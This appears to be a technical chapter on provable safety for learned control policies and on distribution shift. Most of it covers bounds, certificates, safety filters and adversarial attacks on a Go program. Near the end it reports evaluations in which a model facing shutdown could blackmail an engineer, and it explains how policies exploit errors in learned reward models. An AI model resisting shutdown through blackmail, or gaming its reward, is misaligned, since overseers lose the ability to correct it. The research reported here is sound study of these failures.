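A good prior tightens the PAC-Bayes bound. In *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021) train the prior on one part of the data and use the rest to compute the bound. If the second part leaves the prior unchanged, the KL divergence is zero and the result is a test-set bound with a slightly larger penalty.

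Majumdar and colleagues also derive a version of the bound for a changed distribution of environments. The user must supply a limit on the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. In their test, the new obstacles had radii 11 centimetres larger on average, which gave a divergence of 0.082. With 10,000 training environments, the guaranteed failure rate was 18.5% and the measured rate was 8.0%. More data would not help much, because a policy that fails 5.6% of the time in the old environments could fail up to about 17% of the time in some distribution within that limit. If the new distribution includes anything the old one could never produce, such as snow, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

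### What twenty robot trials can show

Trials on real robots are slow, so often only a few are run. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which is consistent with the guaranteed 88.6% but on its own shows only that the success rate is at least 72%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee concerned simulated environments, and the flights were partly a test of the simulator. They rule out a gross mismatch between simulation and reality, but not a ten-point drop in the success rate.

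Comparing two policies is harder still. Suppose a second controller had succeeded in 14 of 20 flights. If the two were equally good and had 8 failures between them, the first would do at least this much better by luck about 12% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 90% and 70% requires about 50 trials of each policy (for a one-sided test at the 5% level). For 90% against 85%, it requires about 540. Showing that one large robot policy beats another by a few percentage points therefore takes hundreds of trials, regardless of the size of the networks.

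### Conformal prediction

While test-set bounds limit an average, conformal prediction sets a threshold that the next episode will probably not cross. Suppose a delivery robot's network predicts where pedestrians will walk, and an engineer records its largest error in each of 99 episodes. If the next episode comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 errors. The chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error is therefore at most 5%. If the robot plans its path with a margin of that size, the margin has at least a 95% chance of being large enough in that episode. The guarantee holds even if the network predicts poorly, though the margin will then be wider.

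The 5% is an average over possible sets of 99 recorded episodes as well as over the next episode. For about one set in 20, the chance that an error exceeds the threshold is actually above 9%. As usual, rare events also require many episodes. A threshold that errors exceed with a chance of at most one in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded episodes.

When the policy uses the threshold, the robot keeps a greater distance from pedestrians, who may then walk differently. If they do, the recorded errors no longer represent the ones the robot will face, and the engineer has to collect new episodes with the margin in place. These may change the margin again.

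### Averages, groups and worst cases

These methods bound only averages, but the engineer chooses what to average. If occasional disasters matter more than expected return, the engineer can set the score to 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise. The methods then bound the probability of a disaster.

Averaging over situations is harder to avoid. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, covered about 50 million driverless miles. It found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers overall but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's larger dataset, injury crashes in Austin were 79% below the company's benchmark, so the earlier figure may have been noise. Differences between types of crash look more reliable. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48%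 below it.

Engineers can bound the failure rate for separate groups of situations if they define the groups in advance, but each group needs its own data. Suppose 1,000 flawless episodes divide evenly among 100 kinds of situation. The bound on the overall failure rate is 0.3%, but the bound for any one kind is 26%, and a bound that holds for all 100 kinds at once is 53%. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% for every kind at once would take about 76,000 flawless episodes. Testing cannot guarantee anything about a single situation that never recurs unless we assume that similar situations have similar outcomes, because a policy could be certain to fail there and still pass every test.

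Gurgen and colleagues combine an average over environments with a worst case over disturbances such as wind. Their planner chooses from a library of short manoeuvres, and for each manoeuvre they compute a funnel, a region certain to contain the robot as long as the disturbance stays below a set strength. They count an environment as a failure if any part of the funnel touches an obstacle, even if the robot would have missed it. A PAC-Bayes bound on that stricter cost holds for every permitted disturbance, including ones that never occurred in training. The bound still averages over obstacle layouts, and the funnels are only as reliable as the equations of the robot's motion.

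## Proofs about a policy acting in a modelled system

Test results bound a policy's average performance, so they give no guarantee about one rare situation. If an engineer knows the equations for how a system moves, a proof can cover every state in a region, including states that no test has reached. Most such proofs use a certificate function, which assigns a number to each state. The engineer checks how that number changes over a single step, and the result then holds for a run of any length.

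### Energy, barriers and expected decrease

The oldest certificate functions are Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) compares them to stored energy. A Lyapunov function W is smallest at a resting point and falls along every path near it. Suppose a controller halves a cart's distance x from its resting point on each step. Then W = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value. The cart approaches the resting point and never leaves any region W ≤ c that it starts in, so if the nearest wall is 3 metres from the resting point, a cart that starts closer than that never hits it.

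Control barrier functions prove safety without requiring the system to settle anywhere. In the definition that Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a function h is zero or positive on a set of safe states, and in each of those states some available action u must satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. h may fall while it is large, but not at the edge of the set, where h = 0.

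Consider a car that drives towards a wall at speed v and can brake at up to 5 m/s². The distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/10, is a barrier function. The distance d alone is not, because a car one metre away at 10 m/s will crash however hard it brakes. With α(h) = h, the condition limits the car's acceleration to 5(h/v − 1). At 10 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when it is 30 metres away, but may not accelerate at all at 20 metres. It must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 15 metres, and fully at 10 metres.

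In a random environment, an unlucky step can raise even a well-chosen W, so the usual condition is that W falls on average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use this idea to prove that a policy reaches a target, without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. Their certificate, called a reach-avoid supermartingale, has to meet four conditions:

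- W is never negative.
- W is at most 1 in every starting state.
- W is at least 1/(1−p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where W is at most 1/(1−p), the expected value of W after the next step is lower by at least some fixed ε > 0.

For p = 0.95, the unsafe level is 20, so a run has to climb from 1 or below to 20 against a downward drift. To bound the chance of this, write λ for 1/(1−p), and let Mₜ be the value of W at step t, frozen once the run reaches the target or W reaches λ. The expected value of Mₜ never rises, so it is at most 1. Since Mₜ is at least λ in the runs that have reached λ, and at least zero in all others,

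$$1 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[M_t] \;\ge\; \lambda \cdot \Pr(W \text{ has reached } \lambda \text{ by step } t).$$

The probability of reaching λ is therefore at most 1/λ = 1−p. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds for every t, and so for a run of unlimited length. It needs W to be nonnegative, because large negative values in some runs could otherwise offset high values in others. The fixed decrease ε also means that a run takes at most 1/ε steps on average to reach either the target or λ, so it eventually reaches one of them with probability 1.

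Unlike a test-set bound, this guarantee holds separately for every starting state. The probability p covers only the random disturbances in the model.

### Guessing a certificate and checking it

Checking a certificate is easier than finding one. Abate describes a general method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which a learner proposes certificates and a verifier looks for errors in them. Žikelić and colleagues apply it as follows:

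1. They train a policy with PPO.
2. They train a second network to represent W, penalising it wherever it violates a condition at a set of sample states.
3. The verifier lays a grid over the whole region and checks a slightly stricter decrease condition at the grid points. Because the networks and the system's equations have bounded slopes, the extra margin covers all the states in between.
4. If the check fails, they add the failing states to the training set and train both networks again.

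Only the verifier has to be correct, so the learner can be unreliable. In 2022, the method certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding two obstacles. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 units.

The policy can make a proof easier or harder to find. When Žikelić and colleagues started from poorly trained policies and kept them fixed, they found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When they trained the policy together with the certificate, they obtained guarantees of 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance, but still found no certificate for the pendulum.

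The grid limits this method to small systems. With 100 points per dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 points and a ten-dimensional one needs 10²⁰. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds the verifier's bounds into the training loss, so that a loss of zero is a proof, and refines the grid only where the certificate is failing. This approach worked on systems with up to five dimensions.

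For larger systems, up to at least ten dimensions, Kong and colleagues check sampled states instead. This gives a PAC guarantee that, with high confidence, the conditions hold on all but a small share of the region. In ten dimensions, a box spanning a quarter of the range in every direction contains only about a millionth of the volume, so the conditions could fail throughout such a box without violating the guarantee. The argument above would then no longer bound the risk for a run that passes through the box.

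### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a function that assigns a number to each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that, with suitable rewards, a policy's value function V is also a certificate. The simplest case is a policy that must keep returning to a target. The reward is 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere, so outside the target the Bellman equation reduces to V(s) = γ𝔼[V(s′)]. Rearranging gives

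$$\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V(s) > 0.$$

The value V rises on average until the agent reaches the target, so W = 1/(1−γ) − V falls on average. W is never negative because no policy's return can exceed 1/(1−γ).

The theorem requires that the policy already reaches the target with certainty, in an expected H̄ steps or fewer for some fixed H̄. The average decrease is then at least (1−γ)γ^(H̄−1), or about 0.0037 for γ = 0.99 and H̄ = 100. Similar results cover every specification in linear temporal logic (LTL). These results are consistent with the earlier finding that agents cannot learn many LTL objectives from samples, because checking the certificate relies on known transition probabilities.

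The experiments used a 20×20 grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. For each of eight specifications, Abate and colleagues calculated the value functions exactly for one policy that satisfied it and one that did not. All eight satisfying policies gave valid certificates, and none of the others did. These results matched those of PRISM, a standard program for checking finite models, in every case.

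Since PRISM can settle such small problems directly, the method would be most useful for large or continuous systems, where a network has to estimate V. If the estimates are wrong by up to e, the apparent one-step change can be wrong by up to 2e. In the example with γ = 0.99, the check is only certain to succeed if errors stay below about 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 100. Abate and colleagues leave experiments with networks to future work.

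### Shields and safety filters

An engineer can also leave the learned policy unverified and use a safety filter, or shield, to check each action before the system carries it out. Wang and colleagues describe three parts of such a filter: a fallback policy that keeps the system in a safe set, a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, and a rule for replacing actions that do not.

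Suppose the car is 15 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, and the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². The filter replaces this with the nearest permitted action, braking at 2.5 m/s². If the car starts in the safe set, it stays there whatever the policy outputs, so the policy can be a network of any size, even a badly trained one.

The guarantee is weaker if the monitor can make mistakes. Žikelić and colleagues note that some shields for random systems only guarantee that each action is safe with a certain probability. If that probability is 99.9% per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is about 37%.

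A filter also needs a safe set large enough that it doesn't keep overriding reasonable actions. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest possible set, but its standard numerical form uses a grid over all the states, so it is practical only in low dimensions.

### PS2-RL

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing the safe set in advance. Their method, PS2-RL, has four main parts:

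- **Certified base set.** Around a steady state, such as driving straight along a lane at 5 m/s, a simple linear controller can keep the system within a small region. A Lyapunov function proves this.
- **Learned backup policy.** Reinforcement learning trains a network to return the system to the base set without breaking the safety constraint. The network's return is βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps, where β is a discount factor, and zero if it fails, so quick recoveries score higher.
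- **Safe set defined by simulation.** A state counts as safe if the backup policy, simulated from that state for a fixed time, reaches the base set without a violation. A poor backup policy makes this set smaller but does not invalidate the guarantee, so nobody has to verify the network.
- **Projection layer.** A final layer replaces each action of the main policy with the closest action that keeps a safe return available. Gradients can pass through this layer, so the main policy learns with it in place.

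Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks in which the path to follow was designed to leave the safe region. In one, a vehicle with a three-dimensional state had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while following a path that swung out to 2.5 metres. In the other, a drone with a ten-dimensional state (position, velocity and orientation) followed a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 episodes with each resulting policy. The table gives the results for the drone.

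| Method | Safe episodes | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Filter based on a control barrier function | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Heavy penalty for violations, no filter | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Light penalty for violations, no filter | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

Much of the improvement came from learning the backup policy. The learned policy could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Removing the projection layer after training left no safe episodes. Adding it only after training made every episode safe, but tracking errors were 41–45% larger than when the policy had trained with it.

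In the lane-keeping task, the policy trained with a heavy penalty also had no violations in 10,000 episodes, but it had no safety guarantee and its lateral error was about twice that of PS2-RL. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the average failure rate of the ten policies in similar runs. The theorem for PS2-RL rules out failure from every starting state in the safe set.

PS2-RL scales better than a grid because it simulates only from the current state. The computation needed for the simulation grows roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions. Yun and colleagues used a grid of 4.9 million points to measure the vehicle's safe set, and the same resolution in ten dimensions would need about 2×10²² points.

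The main assumption is that the dynamics are known and deterministic, given by either equations or a differentiable simulator. If a gust of wind pushes the drone, its next state will differ from the simulated one, and a safe return may no longer be possible. The controller must also act often enough for the checks at separate moments to cover the time between them. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, constraints based on camera images and tests on real hardware to future work. They argue that formal guarantees for a policy are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

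### Small changes to the input

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against changes in what the policy observes, and it needs no model of the system. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard form for image classifiers in 2019, and Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended it to policies in 2021. The engineer adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. If the policy succeeds with probability p under this noise, and an adversary then shifts the observations by a total of at most r, the policy still succeeds with probability at least

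$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The guarantee holds because a small shift changes the distribution of the noisy observations only slightly. With p = 95%, a shift of r = σ leaves a success rate of at least 74%, and a shift of 1.64σ leaves at least 50%.

The radius r covers the whole episode, since it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at all steps. A total of 1.64σ therefore allows a shift of 0.164σ per step over 100 steps, but only 0.0164σ per step over 10,000. Finite testing also limits the radius. After 1,000 noisy episodes without a failure, p is at least 99.7% at 95% confidence, which guarantees a success rate of at least 50% up to a radius of 2.75σ. A million such episodes extend this only to about 4.5σ. Adding more noise increases the radius but usually makes the policy perform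 worse.

The guarantee applies to the policy with noise added, and it assumes that the adversary changes only the observations, not the system. The radius measures numerical distance, which may have little to do with meaning. For example, changing one word can reverse an instruction.

A related certificate for a single decision shows only that the policy's most likely action will stay the same, not that the action is safe. For example, a driving policy that always accelerates would be certified at any radius, even when accelerating is unsafe.

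### Could such proofs cover general AI systems?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe system would have a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. For the PS2-RL drone, these are the equations of flight, the 3-metre ceiling and the theorem about the projection layer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach in its research agenda.

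The world model is the most disputed component. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to overestimate what could happen. Andrew Dickson argued in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model.

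Supporters hope that AI systems can learn suitable models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which a learned model's error can be measured, and other work that uses learned dynamics to guarantee safe policy improvement. But the error measured on existing data may not match the error in the states a new policy reaches, which is the coverage problem from offline learning. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

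A model that includes too many possibilities can also make safety impossible to prove. For example, an agent that sends email needs a model of how people will respond. If the model allows every response, some will lead to harm, so no email can be proved safe. Ruling out the harmful responses requires reliable predictions about people.

An engineer can at least check the model during use. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) does this with a betting scheme. In one example, the model assumes that a robot moves forward on three quarters of its steps and slips back by the same distance on the rest. A monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. With the largest stake the method allows, its wealth is multiplied by 1.75 after each slip and by 0.75 after each forward step. If the model is right, wealth does not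 grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the robot actually slips half the time, the alarm typically comes after about 22 steps. The method limits false alarms but not missed ones, and an alarm can come too late to prevent harm.

A robot's specification can be as simple as the drone's ceiling, but temporal logic can also express more complicated rules. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices and never enter an occupied conference room. Someone still has to define "occupied" in terms of what the robot's sensors record.

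Language-model agents usually receive their rules in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations into formal language usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. For example, a formal version of "do not delete customer records" might forbid the delete command but allow the agent to overwrite every record. A proof that the agent obeys this version would be valid but would give false assurance that the records are safe.

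Narrow specifications are more promising because they need only a narrow world model. To prove that an agent never writes outside its own folder, an engineer has to model the operating system but not the people who will read the files.

Some objections to the verifier are theoretical. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verifier is limited by a mismatch between what its formal system can describe and the amount of information in a particular case. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar limit in its title. These results leave some safe systems without a proof, but the proposal needs a proof only for the deployed system. Designers can choose a system that is easier to verify, as Žikelić and colleagues did by training policies together with their certificates.

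Another option is to turn part of what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify the code. *The Singapore Consensus* illustrates the limits of this approach by analogy with a physicist, who could typically write a program to steer a rocket but not one that reproduces how they recognise their own mother.

Filters avoid analysing the network, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes runtime monitoring as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. But the guarantees from monitoring cover only one step or a few. In one study of agents that use tools to carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead them to complete the task safely. One difficulty may be the lack of a fallback. The drone can return to its base set, but an agent halfway through a series of linked bank transfers may have no equally safe state, because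 stopping could do as much harm as continuing.

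## Deployment that differs from training

Learning theorems guarantee a good policy only for the MDP in which the agent trained. Similarly, a proof holds only for the model it assumes, and a test-set bound holds only for tasks like those in the test. But robots trained in simulators are eventually used outside them, and language models receive prompts unlike any in their training. How much worse a policy can perform in deployment depends on what changes and on whether anyone is trying to make it fail.

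### Small errors over a long episode

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, compares one policy's return in two environments, such as a simulator and the real world that share the same rewards but have slightly different transition probabilities. A version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) breaks the difference in return down by time step.

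Let P and V be the transition probabilities and the policy's value function in the real world, and P̂ and V̂ the same quantities in the simulator. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

$$\hat V_h(s)-V_h(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{s'}(\hat P-P)(s'|s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\big(\hat V_{h+1}(s')-V_{h+1}(s')\big)\Big].$$

The first sum is the error from this step. The second is the same difference in value one step later, averaged over the states the policy reaches in the real world. Substituting the equation into itself until the episode ends leaves one error term per step.

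Suppose the total variation distance between P̂ and P is at most ε, so that at most a share ε of the probability goes to different next states. If each reward is between 0 and 1, an error at step h can cost at most ε(H−h), because only H−h steps remain. Adding these up gives

$$|\hat V_1-V_1|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

In a 200-step episode with an error of 0.001 per step, the policy can lose up to 19.9 of a possible 200. An error of 0.01 raises the limit to 199, so the bound is vacuous for almost any policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that reward errors are much less serious. An error of 0.001 in every reward adds up to at most 0.2 over the episode.

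The lemma is nearly exact for small errors. Imagine a robot that earns 1 per step in its simulator, for a total of 200, while the real robot has a 0.1% chance on each step of falling over and earning nothing more. The real robot's expected return is 181.4, a loss of 18.6. If the chance of falling is 1%, the loss is 113. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the exact worst case and shows that the original lemma is its best linear approximation. The exact bound is still informative at an error of 0.01, but it guarantees a return of only 87 out of 200, which is not much use if the robot needs to stay upright.

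The simulator does not have to be accurate everywhere. The discounted version of the bound in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the transition error over the states the policy visits in one of the two environments. However, training tends to find policies that exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the error is at most 0.001 in every state, the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound, or about 40 points.

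A language model that answers single questions avoids most of this because its transitions are known and only the prompts change. If 5% of users' prompts are of a kind missing from training and the rest match the training prompts, average accuracy falls by at most 5 percentage points. An agent that takes 200 steps on the web faces the same problem as the robot. With a pass-or-fail reward at the end, an error of 0.001 per step can lower its success rate by 18 percentage points, and an error of 0.01 can lower it by 87.

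### Planning for the worst nearby environment

A robust MDP builds the possible change into the objective. The designer specifies an uncertainty set U(s,a) of transition probabilities for each state and action, and the agent maximises its return under the worst of them:

$$Q_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\min_{P\in U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_{h+1}(s').$$

In the sorting machine with γ = 0.5, always going fast is worth 2.4 and always going slow is worth 2. Suppose the uncertainty set lets the chance of a jam rise from 50% to 60%. Going fast is then worth 2.15 in the worst case and remains the better choice. If the chance can rise to 70%, the worst-case value of going fast drops to 1.93, and the robust policy goes slow.

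This calculation assumes that a machine going slow still never jams and that repairs still always work. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, similarly assume that any outcome impossible in training stays impossible in deployment. Without this assumption, the agent might have to prepare for states it can never visit while learning, and the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially.

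Under this assumption, their algorithm learns a robust policy by acting only in the training environment. Its regret, measured in worst-case returns, grows with √(dK) over K episodes, where d is a robust version of the Bellman-Eluder dimension, and does not depend directly on the number of states. However, the function class must be complete under the robust Bellman update, and a second function class must approximate the solution to the inner minimisation.

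For a large network, these premises are at least as hard to justify as the ordinary ones. The sample bound is also large. With 200 steps, a total variation radius of 0.1, a dimension of 100, a tolerance of 20 points and two networks with a million 16-bit weights each, it is about 2×10²⁰ time steps, ignoring constants.

The uncertainty set also has to be chosen, and no theorem determines its radius. A radius of 0.1 is an empirical claim about how far deployment will differ from training in each state. The usual "rectangular" sets let every transition take its worst value independently, so a larger radius can make the policy very cautious. These sets suit a robot whose wheels may slip more on a wet floor, but they do not help when the robot encounters a staircase for the first time.

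### New levels and the wrong goal

Researchers can measure how well agents cope with new situations by using games with randomly generated levels. In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player must reach a coin. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and a gap remained even with 16,000 training levels.

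Dibya Ghosh and colleagues argued in 2021 that too little data only partly explains why agents do poorly on new levels. An agent that has seen a limited number of levels is uncertain about which environment it is in, even when it can see the whole screen. It effectively faces a partially observable problem, which they call an epistemic POMDP. The best policy for that problem can differ from the best policy for every one of the training levels.

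In one of their illustrations, an agent guesses the label of an image until it gets it right. The agent can learn the label of each training image, so always guessing that label is optimal in training. Suppose a new image is a shirt with probability 60% and a coat with probability 40%. An agent that always says "shirt" and has 20 guesses makes 8 wrong guesses on average. Choosing randomly between the two labels, in the best proportions, reduces this to about 1. An agent that remembers its first guess can say "shirt" and then switch to "coat" if that is wrong, which reduces the average to 0.4. Solving the training MDP perfectly does not require learning either strategy.

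An agent can also remain competent on a new level while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues named this goal misgeneralization in 2022. In their version of CoinRun, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent skilfully ran past it to the end. Until then, going to the end had always meant getting the coin, so the reward had not favored one goal over the other.

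Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that near-optimal training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the wrong one conflict in a share α of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average during training. If training only gets within ε of the optimum, and α is no larger than ε, such a policy is an acceptable result, yet it can fail in every deployment level where the goals conflict. The theorem does not give the probability of this outcome.

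Their remedy is to minimise the largest regret over all levels instead of maximising the average return. An adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of optimal play, so an agent that ignores the coin soon trains mostly on levels with a displaced coin. If the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore average regret of at most ε under any distribution of levels.

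The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can generate, assumes a correct reward on all of them, and depends on the adversary finding the bad ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this last condition in three maze games, varying the share of training levels in which the goals conflicted. Ordinary training on a fixed distribution needed a share of about 10% to be robust in two games and 1% in the third. A method that edits levels and calculates regret exactly was robust at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

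Computing exact regret requires the best possible score on every level, which is rarely known outside such games. When the same method estimated regret from the best score the agent had achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. High scores on the conflicting levels were hard to reach by chance, so the adversary's estimates of regret were too low.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) observe in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can also stall when some levels have regret that no policy can remove. Once the agent's regret is no higher than this on any level, the adversary keeps choosing those levels, even if the agent could still improve on others. They propose a refined objective that lets learning continue.

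### Opponents who study the policy

A Go program that learns by playing itself can face distribution shift even though the rules are identical in training and in use, because its opponent is part of its environment. If the opponent makes a move that the program would never make, the next position can have zero probability in training, and the simulation lemma then gives no guarantee.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, including those not seen in training. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to such a strategy. In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the other's past strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the players' choices keep cycling, but their averages approach the equilibrium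 of one third for each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. One opponent won more than 97% of games against a version that searched enough to be far stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training this opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

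The opponent that beat KataGo was bad at Go and lost to amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then capturing the ring because KataGo did not detect the threat. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined three defences:

- **Practice on known attacks.** KataGo's developers began some of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original opponent. New opponents beat it, one of them in 91% of games using an unrelated trick and 6% of the program's training compute.
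- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program beat the opponents from all earlier rounds. A fresh opponent with less than 5% of its training compute won 81% of games.
- **A different network.** A program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network fell to the same kind of attack.

The 91% and 81% figures are for 512 search steps per move, which is enough for superhuman play. Both attacks became less effective as search increased, but the last opponent from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps.

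These results are consistent with the convergence theorems, which assume exact best responses and, in fictitious play, an average over all past strategies. KataGo trains mostly against opponents of its own strength that reason the same way, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that this gives it little incentive to explore. The nine rounds are closer to fictitious play, but nine opponents are very few for a game with so many strategies. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which humans found easy to defend against. The program had therefore learned to handle particular examples without learning the general rule.

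Testing KataGo on more games would not have revealed its weakness, because a test-set bound assumes that nobody chooses the opponent after seeing the policy. KataGo could have won 10,000 games in a row against professionals and still been just as easy to exploit.

### Shift caused by optimisation

Even when tasks and opponents stay the same, training moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the data used to train its reward model. Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that, for a given environment and a data distribution that covers everything, a sufficiently small error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error level, some environments and data distributions allow a reward model to meet that level and still lead to a very bad policy.

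A reward model with a low average error on its training data can still favour a bad answer, and this is hard to avoid for text because a prompt can have so many bad answers. Suppose a prompt has at least 1,000 of them. However someone chooses the training data, at least one of these answers makes up no more than 0.1% of it. A reward model could rate that answer slightly above the correct ones, be right about everything else, and have an average error of only about 0.001. A policy that maximises the learned reward would give that bad answer every time.

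Fluri and colleagues show that the problem can persist when training penalises departures from a starting policy. Suppose the starting model is correct 10% of the time and gives one bad answer 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The reward model matches this except that it gives the bad answer 1.5, so its average error on the starting model's responses is 0.0015. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the optimal policy under the reward model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(10r), where r is the reward model's score, and then renormalises. It therefore gives the bad answer about 60% of the time.

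Milder optimisation is safer. Best-of-64 sampling with the same reward model returns the bad answer about 6% of the time, because it can multiply any response's probability by at most 64. As in offline learning, the average error can grow by at most the largest such factor, but here the training algorithm itself increases that factor.

### Alignment training in deployed models

Anthropic has published evidence on how training carries over in its Claude models. In one set of tests, a model acting as an agent learns, for example, that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail the engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce blackmail and similar behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on scenarios that closely resembled the tests (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026).

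Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A dataset with 28 times less text, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the original test and gave better results in the audits.

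Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. They are therefore evidence about distribution shift in general and do not directly test a theorem about reinforcement learning. However, Kutasov and colleagues report that using the same prompts in reinforcement learning had similar effects. They also ran separate reinforcement learning experiments on harmful requests, adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the prompts. The tools were of no use for the requests, but misbehaviour on the agent tests fell slightly faster with these additions, and the difference was statistically significant.

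Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a research team's general assessment of alignment training, which combines several methods, so it isn't a measurement of reinforcement learning alone.

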